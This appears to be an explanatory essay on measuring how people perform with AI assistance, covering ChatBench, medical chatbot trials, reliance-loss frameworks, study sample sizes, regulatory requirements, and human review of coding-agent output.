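Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured the difference by turning benchmark questions into conversations. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024. For those nine, about half the workers tried each question alone first, and the rest went straight to the chatbot. Workers could write to the chatbot however they liked and earned 10 cents for each right answer.

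Each model also answered every question 50 times without a user. In one test, it had to reply with a single letter, as on many public leaderboards. In the other, it answered freely and GPT-4o identified the option it chose.

The single-letter scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text scores differed by 10. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama on the free-text test. Among people using the models, its lead was nine points when they went straight to the chatbot and five when they answered first. A company choosing between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone might reasonably decide differently after seeing the results for people using the models.

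Scores for the model alone also only weakly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation was about 0.45. If people had matched the model's accuracy on each question, it would have been at least 0.88, even allowing for the small number of answers per question.

Only 34% of the conversations followed the sequence assumed in benchmarking, in which the user copies the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o, working alone, had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often after the user had asked a slightly different question or left something out. The low trust that Kong and colleagues estimated from the same dataset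 therefore can't fully explain the lost accuracy. An experiment in which everyone sees a fixed recommendation would miss these failures, because they happen before the user has any correct advice to reject.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use either one of three language models from 2024 or any source they would normally use. Participants read medical scenarios and said what the patient might have and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

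| | Models alone | People with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than those without one. When tested alone, the models had read the full scenario, but participants had to describe it in their own words and sometimes left out important details. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or less clearly. The models are old now, but a stronger one doesn't necessarily close the gap, as doctors in the 2026 kidney trial still performed well below GPT-5 alone.

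### What an ideal user could achieve

Comparing a team with its members shows whether it fell short, but not how much better it could have done. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure this room for improvement by comparing real users with an ideal one. The ideal user sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer. She knows how often the person and the AI are each right on similar cases, and picks the answer more likely to be right. She sometimes chooses wrongly because she has only the evidence available at the time, whereas the oracle ceiling assumes that someone always knows which answer is right.

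Take 100 yes-or-no cases. The person and the AI are both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40:

| | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| AI unsure | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The AI alone gets 74 cases right and the person alone gets 66. The ideal user follows the AI when it is confident and keeps her own answer when it isn't, so she gets 50 + 18 + 14 = 82 right. A user can therefore gain at most eight cases over the AI.

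Now suppose that a real user follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and ignores its confidence. On average she gets 72 right, ten fewer than the ideal user. Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall in two:

- **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. This user follows it in 75% of disagreements and the ideal user in 50%. An ideal user who had to follow it in 75% would get 78 right, so overreliance costs four cases.
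- **Discrimination loss** comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. It accounts for the other six cases, because the real user gets 72 right with the same level of reliance.

To compare experiments, the researchers divide each loss by the possible gain. Here that gives 50% and 75%, which add up to more than 100% because the team did worse than the AI alone.

The split matters when someone tries to fix the problem. A developer who noticed only the overreliance might warn this user to trust the AI less. If the user then followed the AI in half of their disagreements but still ignored its confidence, she would get 70 right instead of 72.

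The ideal user in this example follows wrong advice twice and rejects correct advice six times. By the usual definitions, these decisions count as both overreliance and underreliance, even though nobody with the same information could do better on average.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of complementarity. In another, the logic-question task from Bansal and colleagues' study of explanations, the teams were complementary but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI slightly too often, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations that help users spot the AI's failures might therefore do more good than ones that raise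 or lower their general trust. In the last experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

It is hard to estimate what an ideal user would do when every case is different. The main calculations treat the cases in the experiment as the only possible ones, which makes the ideal user unrealistically well informed. The conclusions held when similar cases were grouped to get a more cautious estimate.

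### A protocol for testing a team

The faults in past experiments suggest what a good test should include:

1. Measure the person alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases, and assign conditions at random. Test the AI in the form that users will meet. In ChatBench, the single-letter test was twice as far off as the free-text one.
2. Ask some users for their own answer before they see the AI's, and let others go straight to the advice. The first group shows who changed a right answer to a wrong one. The second shows how people behave when nobody makes them answer first.
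3. Report results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. Overall accuracy can hide a fall in corrections.
4. Split the results by the user's skill and by type of error, such as misses and false alarms. Measure skill on separate cases, so that regression to the mean doesn't look like a benefit for weak users.
5. Recruit the people who will use the system, and give them their normal tools and time. Tell them how the researchers will score their answers and how common positive cases are.
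6. Give feedback if users would get it at work, at the speed they would get it. To find out whether feedback helps, give it to a random half.
7. Repeat the sessions over weeks or months, and test people without the AI again at the end.

The last step is expensive, but a short study can't replace it. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by an international group of medical device regulators, warns that overreliance may develop over time and that early testing may not detect it. The draft also lists fatigue from constant checking and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge. A final test without the AI would show whether users had lost skill.

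A fair comparison also needs equal numbers on each side, either one person and one AI answer or a vote of several people and a vote of as many AI answers. Shi and colleagues compared the vote of three people with a single answer from a model. If three people are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right on 78.4%. The vote would be more accurate than an AI that is right on 75%, although each person alone would be less accurate. Real people's errors overlap, so voting usually helps less than this, and a clinic with one doctor per case gets none of the benefit. The opportunity that Shi and colleagues found therefore applies to committees, and could be different for a single reviewer.

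### How many decisions a study needs

Small improvements take a lot of data to detect. If one group is right with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and the other with probability *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 80% accuracy from 83% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1411) / 0.0009, or about 2,600 decisions per group. The final stage of the blood-vessel experiment had 2,320 decisions split among three assistants, so it could reliably detect only much larger differences.

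Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better than others. If each person makes *m* decisions, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many, where ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different cases. With a ρ of 0.05, detecting the same three-point difference takes:

| Decisions per person | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
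| 10 | 3,800 | 380 |
| 40 | 7,700 | 190 |

Increasing each person's workload from 10 decisions to 40 only halves the number of people a study needs. Fewer people are often enough if each works both with and without the AI, since differences in skill then largely cancel out. Decisions also cluster by case. If everyone judges the same 40 scans, adding more people gives a more precise estimate of how the AI affects decisions on those scans, but does little to show how it affects decisions on others.

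Measuring correction rates takes even more data, because only the cases the AI gets wrong count. Telling a correction rate of 40% from one of 50% takes about 385 AI errors per group. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that means 3,850 decisions per group, and if it is right 98% of the time, about 19,000. Researchers can reduce the number of decisions needed by adding cases that the AI gets wrong. But users then see the AI fail more often than it would at work, and they may check it more carefully as a result.

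### What regulators ask for

Medical device regulators already want evidence of how the human–AI team performs. The seventh of the ten principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) is to assess the team's performance in the setting where people will use the device, "rather than just the device in isolation". The principle mentions users' skill and expertise, their understanding of the model's output and limits, and the potential for overreliance.

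American, Canadian and British regulators published the original principles in October 2021. The FDA's page *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now directs readers to the January 2025 version. The principles are not law, and they don't specify how many users to test or how well the team must perform. The 2026 draft goes slightly further, recommending that makers of devices that influence clinical decisions consider studies that explicitly assess the team's performance and safety. It also mentions "silent mode" studies, in which the AI runs on real cases but nobody sees its output. These could supply the AI-only score that many experiments lack. The draft describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance.

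In radiology, the usual test of a human–AI team is a reader study, in which several radiologists read the same past scans with and without the software, often weeks apart. A 2020 FDA rule on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images required makers to show that it improves readers' performance. This tests augmentation, so a product can pass even if the AI alone would do better than the radiologists who use it. Reader studies also differ from normal practice because readers know that no patient depends on their answers, and the scans often include far more disease than they would see in a normal week.

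The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Article 14, which contains these rules, doesn't set a minimum correction rate or require the team's performance to be compared with that of its members. It relies partly on people's awareness of automation bias, but warnings did not prevent overreliance in the fact-checking experiment.

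These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley, delayed them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14, so standards bodies and regulators still have time to decide what counts as effective oversight. A measured correction rate would be a better test than the presence of an override button.

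### When the AI does the work and a person reviews it

An AI agent can complete a long task, such as writing a program, and hand the result to a person. She then has to decide whether to accept work she didn't do and may not fully understand.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

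Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| What the participant did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
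| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

The reviewers fixed two more defects in other ways. Most reviews failed because the checks people ran were too general. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Some people asked the agent to check its own work, which looks like oversight in a log but may add no independent judgement.

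Skill at the task mattered here too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Prior experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. No comparison group went without this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect, though they presumably spent part of that time fixing it.

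The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users of a good agent. If errors were rare, people might catch a smaller share of them. But some participants felt the tasks were unimportant and said they would check high-stakes work more carefully. Every participant used the agent, so the experiment can't show how often they would have written correct code alone.

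That missing baseline takes much more expert time to measure as tasks get longer. If each task takes a working day, 2,600 unaided attempts would take one expert about 12 years. Planting known defects is a faster way to measure the correction rate, provided the defects resemble the agent's real mistakes. The test should also include correct work, to measure how often reviewers introduce errors. It should record review time too, since an agent saves little time if checking its work takes as long as doing it. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend measuring separately how careful people feel, what they do and whether they fix the defect, because the first two did not reliably predict the third.

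### Can studies with people keep up with new models?

A developer could fairly object that the results of a careful human study will be out of date before anyone can use them. A study of several hundred people can take months to plan, run and publish, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Both models tested in ChatBench are now far behind the best.

When a new model comes out, researchers mainly need new data on the team, because people's scores without AI don't depend on the model and testing the AI alone is quick and cheap. They should still test a small group without AI each time, because people can improve with practice, as the unaided raters in the fact-checking study did.

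Simulated users could also save time. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play a person who asks a chatbot for help with a question and then submits an answer. They trained one version on real conversations about 60% of the ChatBench questions and tested how well it predicted people's accuracy on the rest:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation, GPT-4o users | Average error | Correlation, Llama users | Average error |
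|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Without training, the simulated user made too few of the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training helped, but the predictions for a typical question were still off by 15 to 17 points. For Llama, the trained simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than the correlation from testing the model alone.

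The test also used new questions but the same two chatbots as the conversations the simulator had learned from. Its results therefore don't show whether the simulator could predict how people would do with a new chatbot, which is what a developer most needs to know. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients failed to predict the problems real people had with medical chatbots.

Simulated users are therefore better suited to ruling out poor versions of a system than to approving the final one. A developer could screen many versions with simulated users, then have a panel of real users test the few that remain. The panel would need to test the system again after any update that changes which cases the AI gets wrong.
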